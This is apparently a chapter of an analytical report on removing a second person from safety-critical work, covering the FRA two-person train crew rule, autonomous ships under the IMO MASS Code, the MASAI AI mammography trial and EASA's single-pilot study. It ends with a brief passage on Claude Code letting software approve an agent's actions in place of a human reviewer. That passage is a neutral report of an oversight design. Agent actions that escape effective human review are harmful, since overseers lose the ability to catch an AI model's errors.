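One-person crews can hardly have caused this rise, since nearly all the traffic had at least two people aboard. Longer trains may have caused some of it, but they also distort the rate. A railroad that puts the same freight into half as many trains halves its train-miles, so its accident rate per train-mile doubles even with the same number of accidents. The figures are a reason for general caution, as the FRA said, but they are not evidence about whether a conductor makes a train safer.

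The main change was in the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA would not restrict railroads without evidence of harm, but in 2024 it required them to provide evidence of safety before removing the conductor. The Eleventh Circuit accepted the second approach, quoting an earlier decision: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." This principle is sound for rare disasters, but it does not determine how much protection a regulator should require.

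### Positive train control

The railroads' best technical argument was positive train control (PTC), the American form of automatic train protection. A computer on the locomotive monitors the train's position and speed and receives the limits ahead by radio. It works out where the train must begin braking, warns the engineer, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. PTC is meant to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches set the wrong way.

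PTC makes much of the conductor's checking redundant. If engineers miss 10,000 red signals and conductors would notice 80% of those misses, conductors catch 8,000 without PTC. If PTC works 99% of the time, it stops 9,900 of the trains by itself, and conductors catch only 80 of the remaining 100. The share of these errors that only a conductor would catch falls from 80% to 0.8%, and it could fall further if conductors who trust PTC watch the signals less.

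The FRA replied that PTC still suffered from outages, malfunctions and failures to start up properly, and that railroads were still learning to use it. It also listed eight of the conductor's safety functions that PTC does not perform. The first objection should weaken with time, and a railroad can test it by logging how often the system is unavailable. The second should last longer, because PTC controls speed and cannot replace a person who walks back along the train or sets a hand brake.

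### A procedure for removing the conductor

The rule took effect on 10 June 2024. It requires at least two people to travel with each train and to be able to talk to each other even if one is outside the cab. It exempts some passenger and tourist trains, certain loading and unloading operations, and trains run by remote control. For other freight trains, how a railroad can drop the second person depends on its size and what it carries.

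Smaller railroads (Class II and Class III) can use a notice procedure. If they had run one-person trains for at least two years before the rule took effect, they may continue, even with hazardous materials. They may also start new one-person trains without the types and amounts of hazardous material that the FRA considers most dangerous. In both cases the railroad must send the FRA a written description and adopt operating rules on several subjects:

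- keeping in regular contact with the lone crew member, which matters because some short lines have no dispatcher and some of their trains have no working radio;
- responding to accidents, derailments and leaks at least as safely as with a crew of two;
- clearing a blocked road crossing when emergency services need to get through.

The locomotive must also have an alerter, a vigilance system like the one on BHP's ore trains. The engineer has to test it before departure. Below 20 mph, its warning cycle lasts 110 to 130 seconds, during which a train can travel up to about 0.7 miles. Existing one-person operations had two years to install it.

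A Class I railroad, or any railroad that wants to begin carrying the specified hazardous materials with one person, needs special approval. Its petition must cover 15 subjects, among them the route, the type of track, the maximum speed, the size and weight of the trains, and how many hours the person will work alone. It must also include a risk assessment that:

1. identifies the hazards of moving to one person;
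2. calculates the risk from each;
3. recalculates each risk with the railroad's precautions in place;
4. gives evidence that the result is "as safe or safer" than a crew of two.

The FRA then publishes the petition for comment. It normally decides within 120 days, but a petition it hasn't decided by then stays pending. The agency may attach conditions to an approval and reopen it later, under 49 C.F.R. § 218.135. An approved railroad must report each year on the safety of its one-person trains.

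Before the Lac-Mégantic derailment, MMA left the hazard of one person securing a train alone out of its risk assessment. Under the American rule, a conductor who knows the route can point out such an omission before the trains start running, and the FRA can refuse to allow the operation.

The equivalence standard is hard to apply. A railroad that already has PTC cannot count it as a replacement for the conductor, because the two-person train in the comparison has it too. The railroad can argue only that PTC leaves the conductor less to do. Because there are so few one-person trains to learn from, experts will have to estimate many of the probabilities in the assessment.

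The rule is also generous to established operations. Two years on the imaginary short line amount to 50,000 train-miles, and an accident-free record over that distance would rule out only accident rates about 45 times the national figure or higher. The exemption spares small railroads a disruptive change, but it does not establish that they are safe. The annual reports will not settle that question either, because the rule requires them only from railroads with special approval, and the railroads with the most experience of one-person freight trains need not send any.

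### The railroads' objections

Two trade associations and six railroads challenged the rule in court. The AAR's group argued that the FRA could make only rules essential to safety and had no data showing that this one was. The Eleventh Circuit held that the law gives the agency discretion and does not require "gold-standard quantitative data". It added that the railroads had no evidence that crew size makes no difference. The ruling answers the legal question, but on the facts both sides were relying on the same lack of data.

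Their second objection was about cost. The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment. It left out the wages of conductors whom railroads would otherwise have removed, reasoning that a railroad could avoid that expense by getting approval. The majority accepted this, noting that even the 2016 estimate, which was as high as $27.7 million, included only about $2 million for second crew members.

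Branch's objection is more convincing. She pointed out that the FRA's own lawyer told the court the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule. If so, many railroads will keep paying conductors they would rather do without. A hundred such conductors, at a hypothetical $100,000 a year each, would cost $10 million a year, more than the FRA's estimate for the whole decade. The expense might be worthwhile, but nobody can tell from the FRA's analysis because it did not put a value on the benefits either.

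The railroads also called the approval standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The majority dismissed this as speculation. The railroads would be right if the FRA demanded proof from accident statistics, as the rule of three shows. But the crew-size regulation requires a risk assessment with supporting evidence, and the FRA could accept much less than statistical proof if it wanted to approve a petition. The standard may therefore be strict or lenient depending on who runs the FRA.

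Class I railroads had also suggested ground-based conductors, who would travel by road to trains that needed help. After a delay, they could set hand brakes or open a blocked crossing, but they could not catch an engineer's mistake in the cab. A railroad could test the idea by keeping conductors aboard its trains while also sending ground-based conductors to every call and recording how long they took to arrive.

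Short lines had a narrower complaint, about alerters. The FRA had previously required them only on locomotives that ran faster than 25 mph, and the new rule extended the requirement to slower one-person trains. The judges found that the agency had given good reasons for the change. The FRA's summary of the rule suggests that the alerter requirement may be one of its most valuable parts. The only type of accident the summary identifies as more likely with one person is a train running on after its engineer collapses in a cab without an alerter. An alerter deals with that danger without a conductor, although the BHP collision at Mooka showed that a half-asleep driver can keep resetting one.

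### The unions' case

After the ruling, Michael Coleman, president of SMART, the parent of the largest rail union, SMART-TD, called the need for two people "just common sense". In comments to the FRA, union members and others described conductors catching errors, helping to find faults, keeping a tired colleague alert and assisting one who had fallen ill.

One commenter described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and got the child's attention. Another commenter described a stopped train blocking an ambulance at a crossing, and said the ambulance would have waited far longer without a second crew member on the train. A firefighters' union worried that a lone engineer might fail to tell firefighters what the train was carrying, or might be unable to separate the cars.

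Branch replied that these were anecdotes and that the FRA had not named a single accident caused by having one person instead of two. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* similarly argues that one-person crews have operated safely. Neither the anecdotes nor the small record of one-person operations shows how often a conductor changes the outcome.

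The anecdotes are better evidence about what conductors do. Most of the striking examples concern emergencies and people outside the train, and PTC would not have helped in any of them. A risk assessment that treated the conductor only as a second person watching the signals would miss most of the unions' case.

The FRA also responded to the argument that a second person may not set enough hand brakes. It said that one crew member's failure to do the job does not show the job is unnecessary, and that bad training or rules could be the cause.

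### Where the rule stands in late 2026

On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. Two judges appointed by Democratic presidents formed the majority, and Branch, a Trump appointee, dissented. The trade associations said they were considering their options, according to FreightWaves.

The approval procedure has barely started to operate. First Coast Railroad asked on 8 May 2025 to begin running one-person trains on two of its lines. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026) opened the petition to comment on 14 April 2026, more than eleven months later. The agency allowed 30 days for comment, although the court's account of the rule mentions 60, and said a hearing did not seem necessary. Another agency notice with the same title invited comments on a petition from Georgia Central Railway.

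The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions, commented on both petitions. *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026), its letter on Georgia Central, noted that the federation represented the engineers and conductors whom an approval would affect. Both petitions still appear to be pending. No railroad has to file an annual report until the FRA approves one, so these reports, the rule's main source of new safety data, have not yet provided any.

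The FRA could also change the rule itself. Under President Trump's deregulation orders, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) is reviewing a range of its regulations, including the crew-size rule, and repealing those it considers outdated and redundant. It does not appear to have proposed repealing this one, which its lawyers defended in court. Repeal might not give the railroads what they want, because the FRA expects the federal rule to override state laws on crew size. Without it, trains could again face different requirements at a state line, as they did in Arkansas in the 1960s.

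## Ships with small crews or none, 2017–2026

A ship's flag state, the country where its owner has registered it, decides how many people it must carry, so shipping has no common minimum like the one the American rule sets for most freight trains. In Norway, three cargo ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard, and the companies behind them hope to bring the rest of the crew ashore as well.

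### How a lawful crew can be too small

The IMO's principles of minimum safe manning guide flag states in setting a ship's minimum crew. The owner usually proposes a crew, taking account of the ship's size, machinery, automation, cargo and routes. The flag state judges whether those people could keep the watches, moor the ship, fight a fire and abandon ship. It then issues a document listing the smallest crew allowed and the qualifications they need, though an owner who objects to these requirements can register the ship under another flag.

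The crew must also get enough rest, but a ship can meet that rule on paper and still have too few people for the work. On a small coaster with two watchkeepers who relieve each other every six hours, an arrangement MAIB found on many small traders, each stands 84 hours of watch a week. The STCW Convention normally requires at least 77 hours of rest in any seven days, which leaves 91 for work. That gives each watchkeeper one hour a day for cargo, paperwork, inspections and drills. With a third watchkeeper, each would stand 56 hours of watch a week and have five hours a day for everything else.

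Both crews can be legal. If the other work on the first ship takes more than an hour a day, the watchkeepers must either leave some of it undone or break the rest rule. The flag state may never find out, because the crew record their own hours and may falsify them.

### Yara Birkeland

The *Yara Birkeland* is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn, in southern Norway, to the port of Brevik. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, wanted it to replace 40,000 diesel truck journeys a year. Kongsberg, a Norwegian technology group, supplied the sensors and control systems. The two companies planned from the start to remove the crew in stages, but the dates have slipped repeatedly.

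| Date | Plan or event | People aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Plan to sail with a crew from late 2018 and autonomously by 2020 | |
| By early 2020 | New plan to finish the ship in 2020 and sail autonomously by 2022, followed by a pause | |
| 2021–2022 | Maiden voyage, then commercial service | 5 at first, later 3 |
| About 2023 | Project manager expects autonomy within two years | |
| February 2026 | Trial begins with one engineer ashore for three ships, including this one | |
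| June 2026 | Chief engineer works ashore | 2, according to the plan |

The early dates come from Maritime Business World (2020) and the crew numbers from Kongsberg. Maritime Danmark published the project manager's forecast in *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning*, when the ship had been in service for nearly 18 months. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that works on the technology, published *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, which quotes a researcher as saying that both the technology and the regulations were still immature.

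The best-documented crew reduction is the chief engineer's move ashore. Kongsberg Maritime says that DNV, a private body that checks ships against technical standards (a classification society), first approved the design in principle. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority, the flag state's regulator, were then to oversee tests before full approval. During the tests, a technician ashore would manage the power, ballast and deck machinery, while the master and navigator stayed aboard in contact by radio and camera.

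The number of ships per operator also rose in steps. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for one ship in July 2025 and expansion to two in October. The trial with three followed internal testing in February 2026. The other two ships are the *Marit* and the *Therese*, electric barges owned by the grocery company ASKO.

This is a good model of staged removal because it moved one job at a time and left people aboard who could take over. Its weakness is that it has no published pass mark, such as the longest acceptable delay in answering an alarm. Massterly, the joint venture that runs the shore centre, has listed acceptance criteria for autonomous sailing among the problems it was still working on. Without such criteria, an outsider cannot tell whether the engineer's move passed easily or only just.

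The engineer was also the easiest person to move ashore. Crews had been leaving engine rooms unattended for decades, and a DNV manager called remote machinery support a natural first step because so much of the work was already automated. But an engineer asleep aboard could get up and go to the machinery, while an engineer ashore sees only what the equipment transmits. If a cable catches fire, the people still on the ship have to deal with it.

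The next steps are to move the navigator ashore and then the captain. In between, the captain would be alone on a ship that mostly steers itself, with little to do and nobody aboard to notice if he fell asleep. That arrangement could be more dangerous than either the present crew or a well-run shore centre, so it needs to be tested separately.

The *Marit* is at a similar stage. Her builders designed her to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but in June 2026 she still had two people aboard while awaiting final approval. *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed, already works with nobody aboard. SINTEF puts the reduction in crew requirements at 75% rather than 100% because some of the work has moved ashore. The vessel is a limited precedent for cargo ships, which are larger and have to load, unload and keep to a route.

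### One engineer, three ships

Moving a job ashore saves little labour if every ship still needs its own operator, so the plan depends on one person supervising several ships. The risk that two or more ships will need that person at once grows faster than the number of ships. Suppose, with invented figures, that each ship needs the engineer's full attention 5% of the time. With three ships, two or more need it at once about 0.7% of the time. With ten ships, the figure is 8.6%, about twelve times as high. A storm or a network fault would raise the risk further by causing trouble on several ships together.

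As a remedy, SINTEF describes handing some of the ships to another crew ashore. That crew would have to be free and to work out quickly what was happening on a ship it had not been watching.

A harder problem is that the operator may not notice a fault the system misses. In normal operation the screens show only the most critical information, and the system alerts the operator when a ship has a problem, so the operator's check depends heavily on the system's own. Skitka's students often missed what their automated aid failed to report, even with the gauges in front of them, and an operator ashore may not have the relevant gauge on the screen.

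People aboard can fill some of that gap by hearing an odd noise or smelling hot insulation. Kenneth Vestly, the technician on the first three-ship shift, told WorkBoat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". If he is right, the trial is evidence that one engineer can look after three ships with crews, but much weaker evidence about three without. While the crews are still there, the operators could measure the marginal catch rate of the people they want to remove next by recording each fault that somebody aboard noticed before the shore centre did.

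### The autonomous-ship code

The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* was adopted in May 2026 and took effect on 1 July, but it is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The code covers each function that moves to a machine or a shore centre, even if people remain aboard to do other work. It is for ships on international voyages, so it does not automatically cover the *Yara Birkeland*.

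The owner first describes what the ship will do, where it will sail, and which tasks people and machines will perform. The flag state then gives preliminary approval, reviews tests and simulations, and decides on final approval. A provisional certificate lets the ship operate during its tests with extra safeguards, within an area and period that the flag state sets. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew could carry one during its trials. This arrangement is less circular than the rule for trials without a night look-out.

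The risk assessment should cover fires, cyberattacks, software failures and unforeseen interactions between systems. One such interaction set two driverless trucks moving in Western Australia while workers were climbing aboard. The safeguards should be mostly independent of one another, and the owner should consider events that could affect several systems at once. If the operation changes, the owner should repeat the affected part of the assessment. The code's example is a shore centre that is approved to control one ship and takes on a second. MMA did not reassess the risks when its oil traffic grew before the Lac-Mégantic derailment.

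The equivalence standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, calls this perhaps the most important concept in the code, but it is vague. A conventional ship could mean one with a rested officer and a look-out, as the rules intend, or a real coaster with two exhausted watchkeepers. An autonomous ship might be safer than the coaster but less safe than the ship the rules intend. The owner and the flag state agree on the criteria between themselves, so two countries could accept quite different risks under the same wording.

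#### Fallback states

Each ship has an operational envelope, the set of conditions in which it can operate safely, including area, traffic, weather and the quality of the data link. If a sensor fails but the ship can still operate within its envelope, it may continue. If it leaves the envelope, it should alert its operators and enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested. Anchoring might be right for a ship that loses its link in sheltered shallow water, but not for one in the middle of a shipping lane.

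The designers must also plan how the ship will stay safe in the fallback state and how it will leave that state. BHP's ore train, for example, stopped safely before it ran away. The code also calls for measures to prevent machinery from starting remotely while somebody aboard is servicing it.

#### Operators and the master

Operators should be able to override the navigation system immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it. They should also have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over. These two provisions can conflict. A ship doing 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute, so it travels more than a kilometre while an operator spends three minutes understanding the problem. If the system alerts the operator too late, the operator has formal control but little chance of preventing a collision.

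Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, objects that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The contradiction is partly a matter of wording, because the code defines autonomous equipment as working without human intervention only "under specified conditions". Friedman also doubts that a ship could be fully autonomous if it needed a minimum crew aboard, but he was working from a draft, and the adopted text allows people ashore to count towards the minimum. A practical difficulty remains, because people who rarely need to act must still be ready to do so at all times.

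A human master is responsible for the ship at all times, and may be ashore only if nobody is aboard. The Norwegian plan fits this rule because the captain leaves last. Under the same rule, an owner could not bring the captain ashore and leave a deckhand aboard to fight fires. Only one master can be responsible for a ship at a time, but the chapter on crewing sets no limit on how many ships one master can be responsible for. The master should be able to take control of a ship throughout an emergency, so somebody else must be ready to look after any other ships.

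### Jobs and rescues

Seafarers fear that autonomous ships will take their jobs, according to Baird Maritime's *Semi-autonomous navigation*. The industry's main reply is that it cannot find enough officers. In 2021 two shipowners' associations, the International Chamber of Shipping and BIMCO, forecast a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026. SINTEF, which cites the forecast, adds that jobs ashore are easier to combine with family life and open to people who use wheelchairs. Kongsberg staff told Ship Technology that office jobs appeal more to younger people.

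This is a good argument for offering officers jobs ashore. It applies less well to deckhands, whose work with ropes and paint has no equivalent in a control room. Nor does a shortage of officers make a smaller crew safe. Owners would have reasons to cut crews even if officers were plentiful. Massterly lists lower running costs and more cargo space among the benefits, because a ship without a crew needs no crew quarters. But a ship without cabins cannot easily go back to carrying a crew if shore control works badly.

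In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice-president of the classification society ABS, sees the industry turning from fully unmanned ships to supervised ones that still rely on people aboard or ashore. The effects of removing crews may therefore be smaller than critics fear or supporters hope.

The strongest safety objection concerns people on other vessels, who may need a ship's crew to rescue them from the sea. The code calls for a rescue plan, equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place for survivors, but an empty ship has nobody to climb down and lift an unconscious person out of the water. The ship's own accident record would not show this reduced ability to rescue people, though it would show the main benefit, which is that an accident on an empty ship cannot kill its crew.

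### Evidence for a mandatory code

The IMO plans an "experience-building phase" that uses the voluntary code to collect evidence for a mandatory one. Under the timetable in IMO (2026), a working group was to start on the framework for this phase at the Maritime Safety Committee's December 2026 session. The IMO would develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. No outcome from the December session appears to have been announced by 5 December.

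DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) reports that the IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing the experience-building phase, although the committee recognised that the 2032 date might have to change. Governments could therefore make the code binding before they know how well it works. Even so, a binding code with gaps may be safer than a voluntary one that some flag states ignore.

Accident counts are unlikely to settle the matter by 2030. If 40 ships operated under the code for three years without a collision or grounding, the rule of three would exclude only rates above one accident per 40 ship-years, which is two and a half times the rate assumed for ordinary ships in the look-out example.

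The phase will be more useful if it counts more common events, such as overrides, late alerts and entries into a fallback state, and records the hours each operator spent supervising one, two or three ships. Ships under the code should already log enough to reconstruct their automated decisions, but they only have to keep the data for 30 days. That may be long enough for an accident investigator who acts quickly. To compare ships over several years, the IMO would have to collect the logs before shipowners delete them.

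## Two formal tests of removing a second person: breast-screening readers and airline pilots, 2021–2026

Under the timetable for autonomous ships, governments can adopt binding rules before they have finished collecting evidence. Swedish cancer researchers and the European aviation regulator instead studied the effects of removing a second person before anyone approved it. The Swedish trial met a standard its researchers had set in advance. The aviation study concluded that nobody could yet show one pilot to be as safe as two.

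### The second reader of a mammogram

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. European guidelines recommend double reading so that programmes miss fewer cancers, but several countries struggle to find enough experienced radiologists, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures in which screening with double reading still found only about 70% of cancers.

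The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could replace the second reader in most cases. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. After 19 exclusions, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the British figures on guards, which compare two kinds of train that ran on different routes.

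The software, Transpara 1.7, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. Their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. If that figure counts readings, the average fell from 2 readings per woman to 1.12, so about 88% of mammograms had one reader instead of two.

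The researchers first checked for early signs of harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes their interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Detection had not fallen, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive, meaning that doctors called them back for tests and found no cancer. The position paper and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the full results:

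| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why interval cancers matter most

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial needed this measure to show what the missing reader would have caught. Women with a clear mammogram have no further tests, so a missed cancer stays hidden until it causes symptoms or a later screening finds it. Counting only the cancers found at screening could also make overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have done harm, look like success.

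Interval cancers are those that every safeguard in the programme missed. If the second reader caught many of the cancers that the first reader missed, and the software did not catch as many, the AI group would have had more interval cancers.

The measure also counts cancers that no reader could have seen. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists judged that screening had potentially missed 37 of the cancers (31%) and found no sign of the other 82, even in hindsight.

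In the table, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, about one fewer for every seven additional cancers found. Some of the rest would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper takes the additional cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but ruling out overdiagnosis would require longer follow-up.

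### Reading the 20% margin

A conventional trial tests whether two arrangements differ. A small one will probably find no significant difference, which suits anyone who wants to remove a safeguard. A non-inferiority trial starts by assuming that the new arrangement is worse by at least a fixed margin, and it succeeds only if the data rule that out. A small trial usually can't rule it out, so the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the change.

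MASAI's margin was 20%. To pass, the researchers had to rule out more than 1.2 times as many interval cancers with AI-supported reading as with double reading. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial passed. That range includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers.

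The trial passed narrowly. By a rough calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.20. If the two methods had been exactly equal, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing. A four-in-five chance would have required more than half a million women.

The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. A 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers for every 100,000 women. If the Swiss proportions also hold in Sweden, and only missed cancers increased, a 20% rise in total interval cancers would require a 64% rise in missed cancers. The margin is therefore looser than it first appears, although the higher sensitivity in the AI group makes such a rise unlikely.

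### What the trial did not test

Radiologists in the AI group lost a second reader and gained the software's help at the same time, so the trial supports the exchange but does not show that the second reader added nothing. A third group, in which two radiologists read every mammogram with the software's help, would have shown how much the second reader added. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, researchers kept both radiologists, added AI as an independent third reader, and found this better than conventional reading. A programme with enough radiologists might prefer that arrangement.

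MASAI tested one AI system in one country, Sweden, with experienced readers. Even a new version of the same system could change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which used Norwegian data, found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and version 2.1 to 93.5%. The newer version did no better on interval cancers. It may well be safer, but it would send different women's mammograms to a single reader, and MASAI did not test it.

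The trial also kept two readers for the mammograms with the highest scores and one for all the others, so it provides no evidence for removing the second reader from the first group or the only reader from the second. According to AJMC (2026), Gommers said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which might shorten waiting times for patients.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

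European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet. Between 2019 and 2022, the aircraft makers Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to relax this requirement, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but one could leave to sleep during the cruise. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations.

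AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* sets out the manufacturers' case. Pilots would rest better in a rest area than by dozing in the cockpit, and those who flew alone would have to meet higher standards of health and experience. Some long flights that need three or four pilots could operate with two, which would ease a pilot shortage. The manufacturers could also point out that one pilot already flies while the other naps, for up to 45 minutes under European guidance, or leaves to use the toilet.

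EASA applied the usual equivalence standard and commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The researchers listed the situations that a crew of two has to handle, from routine radio calls to engine fires, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, covered fatigue, boredom and waking up, and the other, in an A350 simulator, covered normal flight and failures. Pilots in the experiments were to fly alone for up to 150 minutes.

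#### Incapacitation

Sudden, complete collapse is very rare, but somebody has to notice it when it happens. The report puts its probability at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. In a 1971 study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect everything another pilot would, such as sweating or illogical actions. A member of the cabin crew could check the cockpit every 15 minutes, but would discover a collapse seven and a half minutes after it happened, on average, and most cargo flights have no cabin crew.

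Fatigue is much more common. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The researchers suggested a prompt that the pilot must answer, like the vigilance devices on trains. Such a device can miss fatigue, as it did in BHP's collision at Mooka, where the driver kept answering while barely awake.

#### Waking the other pilot

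If the lone pilot has too much to do, the plan is to wake the other one. This would usually be unnecessary, since pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower and complained of boredom. A complicated failure could make the workload high, though crews varied a great deal. A person who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia, so the second pilot could be impaired just when the lone pilot needs help.

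In the A320 experiment, crews handled an engine fire equally well after a solo period. This is weak reassurance, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. In the A350 experiment, most participants found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. Some emergencies would allow no recovery time. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

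The researchers also noted that healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, but a pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for longer.

#### Cross-checking

During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is a clear example of an error that a second pilot can help catch, though one case can't show how often this happens. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that would replace a colleague's check on every decision.

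### The 2025 conclusion and the plan that followed

In June 2025 EASA reported that "an equivalent level of safety" could not be "sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits and within the limits of the research. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said the finding could not be clearer.

The study is clear about the burden of proof, but it does not estimate how much more dangerous one pilot would be or rule out a future cockpit that is good enough. Rutten and colleagues could not judge several of the proposed safeguards because the manufacturers had given no details of them. The missing details weaken the study as a verdict on the technology, but they are a good reason to refuse approval, since the manufacturers were asking for it.

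The study also expected no economic benefit, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. The promised saving of one or two pilots on a long flight therefore depends on letting the remaining two work longer.

In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation". Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but the study supports the unions' main argument that a colleague does things no current device can do. Both sides can cite a European Cockpit Association survey, covered in *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, in which three in four pilots reported microsleeps in the cockpit. Nobody would notice a lone pilot nodding off, but the survey also suggests that pilots flying in pairs need better rest than they get now.

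EASA next planned a "smart cockpit", with equipment that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness. The equipment would first have to prove useful on ordinary two-pilot flights. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) shows that the smart-cockpit rules were also on hold by October 2025. The US union ALPA still expects pressure for smaller crews to continue (*RCO Update*, 2025). Meanwhile, EASA is writing general rules for AI in aviation, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that its latest concept paper covers systems that could operate with no human present.

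In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration brought back the second pilot on certain older Cessna Citation business jets, ending exemptions that had let one pilot fly them for 40 years. The decision affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemptions' conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). Operators' groups have asked for the data behind the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). Their request is reasonable, because accidents among pilots who ignored the conditions would be weak evidence of how safe one pilot is when the conditions are met.

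### Counting cancers and counting crashes

About 1 woman in 570 in MASAI's double-reading group had an interval cancer, which is common enough for a large trial to compare rates. Suppose that one long flight in 5 million ends in a fatal crash (an invented figure). By the rule of three, airlines would have to complete 15 million flights with a lone pilot in the cruise, without a fatal crash, to show that the rate was no higher. A trial with MASAI's margin and an 80% chance of passing would need about 4.7 billion flights, more than a century of the world's airline traffic.

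Even if airlines could fly that many, no regulator would let them test the removal of a pilot by waiting for crashes, since a single crash could kill hundreds of people. The Swedish researchers could ethically run their trial because they had reason to think the new method was at least as good and could stop if the early results were bad.

The jobs differ too. A second radiologist's only task is to catch errors, and interval cancers measure how well the whole system does that. A second pilot has several tasks, including sharing the workload and responding to emergencies, and no single outcome measures them all.

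EASA's idea of testing equipment with both pilots aboard avoids part of the problem because, unlike the IMO's look-out trials, it would keep the second person in place while evidence accumulated. Drowsiness is common enough that airlines could compare how well an alertness monitor and a second pilot detect it on ordinary flights. Tests involving collapses and bad decisions would need simulators, with actors and planted errors, and enough crews to test a margin fixed in advance. The simulator results would show only how well the equipment handles emergencies the test's designers had thought of.

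## Human reviewers in AI agent workflows, 2025–2026

European regulators kept the second pilot in the cockpit while researchers studied whether one pilot would be enough. The companies that sell AI agents have moved much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic released an option for users of its coding agent, Claude Code, to let software approve the agent's actions instead of a person. In August it made this the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

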